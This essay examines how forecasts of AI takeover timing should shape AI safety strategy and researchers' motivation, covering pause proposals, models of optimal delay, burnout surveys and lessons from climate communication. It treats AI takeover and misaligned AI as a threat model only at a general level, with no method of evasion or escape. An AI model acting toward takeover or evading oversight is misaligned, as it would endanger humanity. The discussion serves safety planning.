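If takeover could come within a year or two, only work that produces results by then can help prevent it. After METR published its findings about Anthropic, Jurkovic (2026) argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that most non-technical people in AI safety were pursuing plans that would produce results too late. He recommended that they persuade companies, or the state of California, to pause AI development or slow it sharply within six to twelve months. Technical staff outside the companies could help people enforce a pause by measuring AI progress and how developers use their computing power, or they could look for evidence of misaligned behaviour. He would also keep some people working on aligning the first automated researchers, in case no pause comes.

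Fixes for current training methods belong with this early work, because AI that arrives in 2027 will probably come from those methods. Security does too, and it would make stopping easier for the company in Christiano's scenario. Forethought adds detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that already exist.

Work for later dates can be slow to produce results. Forethought gives the examples of outreach to school pupils, a strong AI safety field in China, and support for politicians in junior offices who may hold senior ones later. Basic theory, new institutions and the training of researchers also belong here. The further away the date, the less anyone should tailor the work to today's companies, leaders or algorithms. Ord, writing for Forethought, notes that the leading companies and world politics may be quite different by 2035.

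Ord thinks people already working on AI risk may neglect slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one in five chance that AI transforms the world before then. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time once she accounts for AI timelines.

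Ord's evidence includes an organisation he co-founded in 2009 to encourage charitable giving, which more than 10,000 people have joined, and the field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago. He chose these examples after they had succeeded, and plenty of organisations and fields never grow. The 80% also covers only the chance of being too late. Ord acknowledges that direct work has a further advantage now because it is more neglected, and that this can sometimes matter more.

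Some work helps at either date. Better risk assessments, competent officials and safety knowledge shared between companies are useful for today's AI and for whatever follows it. A researcher who spends two years on an early-date problem will also have learned a lot, and can move to a different problem if AI capable of takeover doesn't arrive early.

Basic theory might help even if takeover comes early. Vladimir Nesov, in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), argues that people could hand unfinished theory to automated researchers. A half-developed account of how an ideal agent makes decisions would help them choose what to work on, though it would be useless to engineers in 2027. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement.

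Readers objected that the AIs doing the work might be misaligned, that a flawed theory could send them in the wrong direction, and that company leaders might refuse to use computing power on a topic they didn't respect. One reader guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten. Nesov's argument is best seen as a reason to write down existing theory clearly and explain how to test it, which takes much less time than finishing the theory.

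### How delay changes the total risk

People can influence the date as well as prepare for it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) asks which arrival date for superintelligence would minimize the overall risk to humanity. He uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. State risks, such as an asteroid strike, build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them. Step risks come with a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

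McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research removes about one percentage point. But waiting prolongs other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could reduce. He puts the risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and climate change at 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year of alignment research removes over 300 times as much risk as a year of waiting adds, so if these were the only other dangers, a long delay would be well worth it.

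Other new technologies are a larger concern, especially engineered pandemics. McAleese uses Ord's estimates to calculate that they pose a risk of about 8% this century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08% a year, still less than a tenth of the risk that a year of alignment research removes. But the risk probably won't be spread evenly. If superintelligence arrived just before a dangerous technology, it could protect people from it, and a short delay might leave them without that protection.

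Alignment research is also unlikely to keep reducing AI risk by a full percentage point every year. Suppose instead that each year removes 2% of the remaining risk, which is one point in the first year and less each year after. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of AI going well grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe. If the risk of other catastrophes is 0.08% a year, the best delay is about 130 years. At 0.3% a year, it is about 67 years. At 1% a year, it is only 20 years, and AI would still have a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe when people went ahead.

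So even a pessimist about AI could want it this century if she thought other technologies were dangerous enough. McAleese says the guesses behind the model are very uncertain, and he intends them only to be right to within a factor of ten. An error that size in the other risks would be enough to shorten the best delay from more than a century to a few decades.

The reason for a late date matters too. If AI arrives late because current methods lack an ingredient, Ng's objection applies, and a year of alignment research now would remove much less than a percentage point of risk. If it arrives late because of a ban, chips may be cheap enough by the time the ban ends for many small groups to build AI. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang and thinks it would probably make AI riskier. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that researchers gain time without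 exposing people to more danger from other sources.

The best delay also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, 170,000 of whom die every day, and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, and that aligned superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. On those figures, building it immediately would give them longer expected lives than never building it, as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97%. When he adds the option of waiting for safety to improve, the best delay is usually less than ten years. People who also care about future generations have reason to accept a longer wait, because a catastrophe would prevent those later lives.

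The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 fits either view better than a century-long delay would. On McAleese's original figures, a ten-year delay lowers AI risk by ten points and raises all other risks combined by less than one point. A successful delay also changes how to divide the work, because it makes the early date less likely and later dates more likely. If the person in the invented example had initially given the early date a 40% chance, she should have been fixing current methods, but a pause could make training researchers the better choice.

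### Would better forecasts help?

Miles Brundage, then working on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022) that refining timelines is less useful than people expect. Surveys and expert statements had already established that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and a slightly better survey would probably not persuade someone who still dismissed it. He thought most of the necessary work was the same across a reasonable range of dates: basic safety research, regulation, better risk assessment, and getting capable people into companies and governments.

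Brundage drew partly on experience. He and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but the forecast didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to examine each new system once it existed and win over people who had paid no attention to the forecasts.

Brundage agrees that people should act differently if the choice is between extremes, such as one year and a hundred. That is a large exception to his argument when the disagreement is between takeover next year and next century. His argument is strongest against spending effort to distinguish 2035 from 2040.

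In the invented example, a forecast that raised the probability of the early date from 10% to 20% would not change her choice, because training researchers would still be the better project, but a forecast that raised it to 30% would. If she ignored the 30% forecast and kept training researchers, she would do about 15% less good than she could have. Better forecasts are therefore most useful to people whose options are close in value, and even they may not lose much by getting the date slightly wrong.

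Brundage said he would reconsider if he saw several historical cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline work. Jurkovic's advice in November 2026 may be one, since he based it largely on METR's investigation and an extrapolation from it. But the advice concerns a date about a year away, and Brundage had already made an exception for such extremes. Nobody can yet say whether the change was sensible. If superintelligence does not arrive until 2045, people who dropped ten-year projects to campaign for an immediate pause will have given up something valuable.

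Mowshowitz, reacting to the same evidence, thinks a good plan must work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if the crucial events don't happen that year. He considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility, though not the most likely outcome. He also says he has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built that year likely to go well, so in practice he is asking for a way to get more time.

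Few individual projects could meet that standard. A student who starts a doctorate this year will not finish it in time for 2027, and an emergency campaign does little to prepare for 2080. The standard is more reasonable for a whole field or a government, which can do several things at once. Cotton-Barratt likewise suggested a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late dates instead of one strategy for both.

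Separate efforts can still damage each other. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports working for a global pause that lasts decades, but wants a competent backup plan if the race continues. Under it, companies that take alignment seriously would use whatever lead they have over their rivals to pause for some months at the last moment and do alignment research with their most advanced AIs. He complains that some campaigners would wreck this plan for a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause, for instance by urging those companies to stop even if everyone else carries on.

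Early-date work can also make late-date work harder if people present it with too much certainty. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that a large and confident effort to prepare for imminent AI would look silly if the threat didn't appear on time, and that people might then ignore the more likely later danger. Ord expects some of this reaction when 2027 passes, because many news reports presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

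## Does a distant date weaken researchers' motivation?

Dividing work sensibly between early and late dates achieves little if people can't keep caring about the late ones. A researcher who came to believe that AI couldn't take over before 2126 might have weaker reasons for her work, feel the danger less vividly, or get less done. One of these effects can occur without the others. In Thorstad's simple model, a late date takes away little of the work's value, so her reasons could remain almost as strong while her alarm faded. She might then do less even though she knew why the work mattered.

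### Does a far-off danger feel abstract?

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or the kind of people affected. According to construal level theory, an influential idea in social psychology, people think about remote events abstractly and about close ones in concrete detail. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla et al., 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year beforehand, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, he wonders what to wear and how to get there from his hotel. Likewise, a researcher who expects takeover in 2028 might think about a particular company's next model and what to test on Monday, while one who expects it in 2126 might think about the fate of humanity, which is harder to turn into a day's work.

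Hundreds of published experiments support the theory, but it did badly when 78 laboratories ran four basic tests of it on 11,775 people. In the test that varied time, 2,941 people thought about 19 activities taking place either tomorrow or much later, and chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each. Locking a door, for example, might be "securing the house" or "turning a key". Calderon and colleagues found that people thinking about the distant future chose the abstract description for 9.41 activities on average, compared with 9.09 for people thinking about tomorrow, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations. The original 1998 experiment found a difference of 0.92 standard deviations, which on this scale would be more than three and a half activities.

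Distance in place and in likelihood had no detectable effect. Social distance seemed to have the opposite of the predicted effect until the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions tending to sound nicer. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one for time takes nearly 5,000 people, but the median earlier experiment had 70.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published reply defending the theory, attributes the replication's result to inattentive participants, people answering in a second language, poor translations and confusing instructions. Its reanalysis and a new experiment did find an effect of time. Some of these criticisms may be fair, but when Calderon and colleagues removed everyone who had misunderstood the task, their estimate for time stayed at 0.08. They also tested only how people describe things, not the theory's further claims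 about how people behave. So it would be a mistake to cite construal level theory as settled science to explain anyone's lack of interest in a distant takeover.

A nearer date does not reliably alarm people about AI either. In a March 2024 study of 2,440 US adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some participants that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the shorter timelines generally made people no more worried about losing their jobs, and no keener on retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because participants found it more believable. The participants were members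 of the public rather than researchers, and losing a job is very different from losing control of civilisation, but the result is evidence against assuming that a closer date always makes a danger feel more real.

### Delay and effort

There is much firmer evidence that people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested this with 13,629 people in 61 countries and found broadly the same patterns everywhere. But the participants were choosing between sums of money, and preferring $500 now to $550 next year doesn't show whether someone cares less about people who will be alive in 2126.

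Present bias is more likely to cause trouble. A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens today. Suppose an afternoon of tedious work takes a researcher 8 units of effort and will eventually do 10 units of good, and she counts anything after today at 70% of its value. If she considers doing the work today, the effort counts as 8 and the good as 7, so she puts it off. If she considers doing it next week, the effort counts as only 5.6 and the good still as 7, so she sincerely plans to do it. But when next week comes, the effort counts as 8 again, and she puts it off again.

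The date of the takeover doesn't affect this calculation. If she values the good equally whenever it arrives, she will procrastinate just as much over a danger in 2030 as over one in 2126. But a later date changes how much harm the procrastination does. If takeover is a year away, a wasted week is about 2% of the time left, and if it is a century away, about 0.02%. She may notice this, become more relaxed about wasting weeks, and eventually waste her whole career.

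Field experiments give mixed support for deadlines as a remedy for procrastination. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found that students wanted to set deadlines for themselves, but having them did not raise the share who finished. Present bias was widespread, and students who had it procrastinated on a single task but controlled themselves when the task was repeated. If researchers are similar, the regular experiments, papers and grant reports of a research job may do more to keep them working than any belief about whether AI takeover will come in 2040 or 2126.

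People can be less likely to complete a task when they have a generous deadline than when they have none. In *Procrastination and the non‐monotonic effect of deadlines on task completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2022) invited people to fill in an online survey that would earn a donation for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The group with a month responded least and the group with no deadline responded most, often straight away. Knowles and colleagues suggest that a month may give people permission to put the task off. This is weak evidence about how a date of 2126 would affect alignment researchers, because the task was only a short survey and nobody has told the researchers to finish their work by then.

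### What researchers say drives them

There seem to be no surveys of why alignment researchers do their work, and no studies of whether they work more or less after changing their forecasts. The evidence is testimony, mostly from people who write on the same few websites.

Some researchers are afraid of dying. In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (2022), a pseudonymous 23-year-old man in Britain estimated his chance of dying within thirty years. He combined Cotra's forecast of when AGI would arrive with a 7.9% chance, taken from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, that AGI would then cause a catastrophe. He put his chance of being killed by AI at 3.7%, against 5.3% for all natural causes. By his estimate, if he died within those thirty years, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the reason.

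He was annoyed that people called AI safety a "longtermist" cause, meaning one that matters mainly because of future generations. He thought the label made the danger sound remote and philosophical when it threatened him and his friends. But he admitted that self-interest probably couldn't justify the career, since one person can barely change the risk. When readers pressed him, he said that he worked on AI safety because of the good it would do, and that he was looking for other perspectives that "better feed in to my motivation system".

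One reader objected that the 41% shouldn't motivate anybody, because dying young is unlikely and people who do die young tend to die of things that kill the young. By the same arithmetic, the reader said, buses would look more important than Alzheimer's disease. The author replied that a person hit by a bus at 23 loses perhaps sixty years, while someone spared Alzheimer's will soon die of something else. He has a point about the years, but the reader is right that the striking figure comes from leaving out everyone who lives to be old.

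A late date would destroy this kind of motive. His figures imply about a 47% chance of AGI by 2052. If he lowered that to 5%, AI would account for about 7% of his risk of dying young, and if he became sure that AGI couldn't arrive in his lifetime, AI would account for none of it. A second post with the same title adds the hope of a personal reward. Its model gave a 35% chance of being killed by AGI and a 43% chance of surviving it and living to see ageing solved. Someone motivated by that hope would also lose it if AGI came after 2100.

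Duty to future people is less likely to weaken, since a person born in 2120 needs protection whether or not the researcher was ever in danger. Intellectual interest doesn't depend on the date. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls feeling a kind of high when she first took existential risk seriously. She found the ideas as absorbing as a good science-fiction novel, and she had a chance to work on something important that few others had noticed. Her guest, Spencer Greenberg, who runs an organisation that develops psychological tools, thought this was common. In his view, people like having special knowledge about the fate of the world, and the work gives them meaning and a community.

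Rodriguez had always told herself that she worked hard for the results, but she noticed that part of her also wanted her colleagues to admire her and her manager to think well of her. Such motives could keep a person working on a distant problem for decades, as long as the people around her respected it, but they could also lead her to abandon it quickly if a more urgent subject became fashionable.

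Most researchers presumably have several of these motives and couldn't say precisely how much each one matters. If takeover were expected to come late, a field that had recruited people mainly by warning them that they would soon die would probably lose more of them than a field that had recruited people who liked the mathematics. This is a guess, because nobody has counted either group.

### What happened when the dates moved

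Researchers' forecasts have recently moved both earlier and later, which offers a rough test of whether a distant date weakens motivation. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people who had expected a leap towards AGI were disappointed, and talk of an AI bubble grew. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI was now effectively disproved.

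*MIT Technology Review* then published interviews with prominent people in AI safety about whether they had lost heart. The interviewer spoke to twenty people, whom Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes as "still deeply committed". Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. The AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time." Kokotajlo was less cheerful, because he thought AI policy was getting worse. Russell said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that even if AGI were merely possible within thirty years, it would be a huge deal and many people should be working on it.

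So a later date relieved these people, and none of them seems to have taken it as a reason to stop. But they had added only a year or a few years to forecasts that were still short, which is very different from adding a century. They were also among the best-known people in the field, with reputations and careers built on the subject, and journalists looking for leading figures don't interview people who have quietly left. Toner's thirty years is the longest span any of them mentioned, and it still falls within most researchers' working lives.

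Forecast timelines shortened in November 2026, after METR's findings about Anthropic. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes a newsletter on AI risk, had already begun to think that momentous changes might come within months rather than years, and Christiano's interview with Patel strengthened that view. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) urged readers to face the situation and quickly steer away from it. Others, such as Jurkovic, changed their plans or told people to change theirs. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting, and thought that many were only then absorbing evidence they should have acted on months earlier.

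These reactions show people changing what they want to work on and how loudly they talk about it, but not whether anyone got more done. A simple way to find out would be to ask a few hundred researchers every year when they expect powerful AI, what they worked on and whether they plan to stay, then see who leaves after the expected dates change. With forecasts shifting as much as they have since 2025, even three or four surveys might be informative.

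### The strain of urgency

The best figures on how people in the field are coping come from a survey that Greenberg's team ran for his conversation with Rodriguez, recorded in June 2026. Between 60 and 110 people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field. 80,000 Hours reports that 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 60% had impostor syndrome, 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilty and 54% felt anxious or worried. Fifty-two per cent said such problems hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

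People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about struggling, so the true rates could be lower. The survey also can't show that short timelines cause the strain. It had no comparison group of people who expect AI to come late, and some respondents work on factory farming, where the suffering is happening now rather than at a predicted date. Young academics, few of whom think they are preventing the end of the world, also often complain of long hours and feeling like frauds.

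Accounts from inside the field suggest that researchers also lose motivation for reasons other than the date. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, written in August 2026 after a summer at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety organisations, describes one resident who arrived well connected and fairly sure of wanting a career in the field. The resident burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain it. People talked about AI at lunch, at home and at parties. The piece also reports a senior programme manager's view that people in the field burn out even without working the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify stopping.

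If the manager is right, a late date might bring less relief than one would expect. A researcher who believes that billions of future lives depend on her can feel guilty about a weekend off whether the danger comes in 2030 or 2130. If the strain comes instead from feeling that time is running out, a later date should help a good deal. Neither the survey nor clinical experience can separate these explanations, though clinical experience confirms that some people have a hard time. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes several patterns besides despair about doom, but therapists mostly see people who seek help.

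Fear may not even produce more work. Greenberg argues that it prepares people for short bursts of drastic action, and that staying afraid for months damages their health, rest and judgement. He compares researchers to Olympic athletes, who don't train at full intensity every day even if winning is all they care about. In Rodriguez (2026), a summary of the conversation, he describes a cycle in which people get frightened, work very hard, burn out and have to stop. He calls guilt a "dirty fuel", a phrase he borrows from Stephen Zerfas. Guilt often works for high achievers, so they are afraid to give it up, but it has downsides and may not last.

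Overwork is a worse choice the further away the danger is. Imagine a researcher who works 20% harder than she can sustain and burns out for good after four years, having done 4.8 years' worth of ordinary work. A colleague who keeps a normal pace will have done more by the end of the fifth year, and over four times as much after twenty years. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, overwork only makes sense if the danger is less than about five years away. Ord's median estimate for when AI will be able to take over is twelve years from now, and even Christiano thinks the people now working on the problem will probably still be needed in a year.

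Urgency can also make a field worse at managing people. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* reports that some senior people were remarkably effective in emergencies but much less reliable at following up, setting clear expectations or giving useful feedback, so a junior colleague might spend a week unsure what her manager wanted. The author suspects that a field built around very high stakes rewards people for responding to emergencies and looks down on management. Experienced people who come from a well-run newsroom or law firm will notice, and some will leave.

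Expecting takeover soon also narrows what people choose to study, through social pressure as well as deliberate judgments about the date. A young researcher may be embarrassed to propose a theory that needs eight years of work when everyone else in the office is talking about next spring. Someone who expects takeover in 2100 can make the opposite mistake and never test anything, because there always seems to be time later.

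Doing something concrete seems to help whatever date a researcher expects. Some respondents to Greenberg's survey said starting practical work had reduced their anxiety. Rodriguez finds it useful to focus on the futures where her efforts could make a difference and let go of those where the problem is hopeless or was never real. That approach would suit someone who expects takeover in 2126 just as well, although they would have to accept never finding out which future they were in.

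### When a predicted date passes

Toner has warned that very short forecasts from some AI safety advocates could damage the whole field's credibility when the dates pass. She is not sceptical about AI, and in the first post of her newsletter she describes how far expectations have moved. In 2016, an essay took 8,500 words to defend the claim that there was more than a 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Many people in the field would now consider such a forecast cautious.

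Critics may reject a forecast before its date arrives. In 2025, one disappointing product was enough for Sacks and Krishnan to pronounce the warnings false, although more than two years remained before the end of 2027, the year in *AI 2027*'s title. The events of 2026 have made their verdict look premature, but in late 2025 several of the *MIT Technology Review* interviewees feared that it would lead Washington to weaken AI policy.

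People inside the movement may also lose patience. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) compares talk about AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise for ever. Its author's parents had lived through predictions of unbreathable air by the 1970s, a population collapse, the millennium bug and the end of the Mayan calendar, and greeted each new one with "Yep. This again." The essay accepts that frightening people makes sense if they are trapped in a burning house, but argues that if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, frightening them only means they die exhausted and scared. It therefore proposes that if the world in 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

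A reader replied that this had the dates wrong, because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. They would therefore expect 2028 to be uneventful. This is a good answer to the charge that their forecasts have failed, but it does less to address the worry about exhaustion, which depends on how long people stay frightened rather than on the accuracy of their forecasts. The proposed test also looks harder to pass than it did in 2025, because AI has changed so much since then that few people would say the world feels the same.

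Some people have arranged their lives around an early date. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, 2025) reports that Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't save for retirement. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues against such choices. It says that people are very receptive to claims that the end is near, and that an apocalyptic mood is bad for both long-term planning and mental health. Saving for retirement is a cheap way to insure against being wrong about the date. It may also make it easier to stay in the field after the date has passed, since people who gave up a lot for a prediction have more reason to feel cheated when it fails.

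Forecasters can protect themselves somewhat by publishing ranges. Lifland and colleagues gave between a 35% and a 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. If 2027 ends without it, they will be no more wrong than a weather forecaster who gave even odds of rain on a day that stayed dry. But a headline has room for only one year, and most people remember only one.

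## How do climate advocates argue about harm decades away?

Climate advocates have spent decades asking people to pay now to prevent harm that will mostly fall on others much later. Carbon dioxide emitted by a power station today will still be warming the planet next century, while the cost of replacing the station must be paid within a few years. Some advocates try to show that the harm has already begun. Others use the future harm to set a limit on this year's emissions, or ask courts and finance ministries to give more weight to people who will be alive in 2100. Researchers have tested advocates' messages on tens of thousands of people, but the evidence on limits and lawsuits comes mostly from observing what governments did afterward.

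### Linking today's disasters to warming

Attribution studies make it partly possible to blame a particular heatwave or flood on climate change. Scientists used to say that nobody could, because the weather varies so much by itself. As Science Media Centre Spain explains, researchers model an extreme event and compare its probability with and without climate change. If a heatwave of a certain strength has a 3% chance of happening in a given year, and would have had a 1% chance without the extra greenhouse gases, warming has made it three times as likely. Over many years, about two in three such heatwaves would not have happened without warming, although nobody can say which ones.

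World Weather Attribution, an international group of scientists, tries to publish while an event is still in the news. During the European heatwave of June 2026, while temperatures were still high, the group concluded that such heat was "virtually impossible just 50 years ago" (Common Dreams, 2026). The heatwave killed more than 2,700 people in two and a half weeks in France alone, according to Carbon Brief's *France's June heatwave caused more than 2,700 heat-related deaths* (2026). Imperial College London's *Climate change increases heat health risks from 2026's May and June heatwaves* (2026) estimates that peak temperatures in Britain are now 2–3°C higher than they would have been in 1976, a summer many older Britons remember for its heat.

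The group found that warming had made 17 of the 22 extreme events it analysed in 2025 more likely or more intense, as Outlook India's *2025 Extreme Weather Pushed Millions to Adaptation Limits* reports. It probably gains credibility by not blaming warming for all of them.

Telling people how much climate change has already affected extreme weather can change what they believe. Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, gave 10,813 people in India, Britain and the United States a short text to read. Some read about cheetahs, some read a paragraph about the dangers of extreme weather, and the rest read the same paragraph with an added sentence about scientists' finding that climate change had made heatwaves or floods at least three times more likely in 2023. The added sentence raised the share who believed climate change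 had made extreme weather more likely by between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The effect was similar for heatwaves and floods, and for "3 times" and "200%". The sentence also made people more worried about climate change, but it had little effect on their support for government action or on whether they clicked a link to learn more.

Surveys suggest a stronger connection with policy. In *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) found that people in 68 countries who linked extreme weather to climate change were more likely to support five climate policies. Living through extreme weather mostly made no difference. *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* similarly found that American participants who blamed climate change for extreme weather paid more attention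 to carbon emissions, relative to financial information, when making choices, while exposure to extreme weather had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Somebody who already wants a carbon tax may be quicker to blame a flood on climate change. Thomas-Walters and colleagues ran a better test by assigning people to messages at random, and found that beliefs about the weather can change while support for policy hardly changes.

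Real disasters have also brought less change than campaigners hoped. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the 2026 heatwaves as crises that have not led to change on anything like the scale of the problem. The essay borrows an explanation from the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks a crisis brings rapid change only when there is also a disruptive movement and a set of ideas ready to replace the old ones. By this account, climate advocates had plenty of crises and ideas but long lacked a strong enough movement.

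### How distant people think climate change is

Guides to climate communication often assume that people think warming will happen to polar bears, or to strangers in another century, so they recommend reducing its psychological distance, for example by telling a town how many more very hot days it will have. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the evidence and finds little support for either the assumption or the recommendation.

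A review of 27 opinion polls from around the world found that in most of them, people saw climate change as happening now and nearby. As early as 1997, 48% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that warming had already begun, according to the environmental news site Grist. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% thought climate change would put their own country at risk within 20 years.

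The review also covered 30 studies that tried to make climate change feel closer. More than 80% of them found no evidence that this made people more willing to support policies, donate money or change their habits. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) gives the example of experiments in which some people watched videos about local effects and others about distant ones. Both groups were equally willing to act afterwards. In some studies, people who thought the harm would fall on faraway places were the most supportive of climate action, perhaps because they felt sorry for the victims.

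Two experiments in *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* suggest why nearness has such mixed effects. People who thought about climate change as distant based their judgements more on how sceptical they were, while those who thought about it as close relied more on how afraid they were. If that is right, a local message should work much better on people who are already frightened than on people who are calm.

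Van Valkengoed worries that the standard advice could do harm. If people often hear that everyone else considers climate change remote, they may conclude that nobody else will act and that they needn't either. The mistaken claim that people feel distant from climate change seems to have spread partly through careless citation. A 2011 British survey is often cited for it, but more than half of the respondents expected to see effects where they lived. Only 6% of the guides that recommend local messages warn readers that the evidence is thin.

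Still, about 40% of Americans see little or no effect of climate change on their communities and expect little in the next 30 years, according to surveys cited in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025). Local messages might still be useful for them. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports that the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu recommends talking to people who are unsure about climate change about nearby floods or droughts and what their children will face in a couple of decades.

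### Testing the messages against each other

Her advice draws on an unusually large experiment. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, asked other researchers to propose messages and tested eleven of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A control group read a passage of literature instead. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and could choose to do a tedious task, picking out numbers that fitted a rule. The researchers paid for a tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight.

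| What the researchers measured | Most effective message | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | 2.3 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| Willingness to share a climate fact online | "Doom and gloom" about the consequences | 12.1% higher |
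| Pages of work done to plant trees | None | No message raised it, and about half lowered it |

The gains are small partly because participants already believed in climate change, scoring about 86 out of 100 on average. That can't explain why no message increased tree planting, because only about half the participants finished all eight pages and the rest could have done more. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five messages seemed to increase tree planting, but the message that made climate change feel closer was not one of them.

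The gloomy message had the most mixed results. It was by far the best at getting people to share something, which takes one click, but it reduced tree planting and, among people who already doubted climate change, lowered support for climate policy. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, similarly describes the movement's reliance on fear, which in the campaigner's experience often produced denial and helplessness.

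Sinclair and colleagues tested 17 strategies on 7,624 Americans and had more success, though they measured people's intentions rather than their actions. The best strategy asked participants to imagine living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. Writing to a child came a close second. Both increased intentions to act without making climate change feel closer, so a vivid picture of the future seems to help even if the future still feels far off. Telling people the size of their carbon footprint, which many environmental organisations do, didn't change their intentions.

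The most recent large test looked at political action. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tried 17 messages on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one gave examples of successful campaigns and told people that joining in would make them happier. It raised a combined measure of public advocacy, such as signing up for newsletters and promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6 points. A message about keeping America's nature pure and sacred raised financial support by 6 points and also worked on Republicans, whom most of the other messages barely affected. Describing climate action as patriotic was the most effective way to get people to write to their representatives. In the control group 41% wrote a letter, and the patriotic message multiplied the odds by 1.27, which implies a share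 of about 47%.

None of these three messages depends on when the harm will come. The letter to a child does, and it did less well here than in the earlier experiments, although it produced the largest rise in financial support among Democrats. Nobody knows how long any of the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to draw conclusions from. Kris De Meyer, a researcher at King's College London, told Grist he doubts that persuasion is the right place to start. He argues that people more often act first and then adopt beliefs that justify what they did, so showing them exactly how to act is more useful than working on their feelings.

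### Budgets and deadlines

Advocates can also set a limit that applies now, however distant the harm feels. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, which was too vague to enforce. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how scientists and politicians made that promise more precise. They first chose a maximum temperature, which they set at 2°C above pre-industrial levels and later at 1.5°C. Researchers then discovered that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, which is the amount people can still emit without exceeding that limit.

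In October 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, estimated that people could emit about 580 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. They were emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year, a rate that would use up this budget in about 14 years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, it would last about 28 years.

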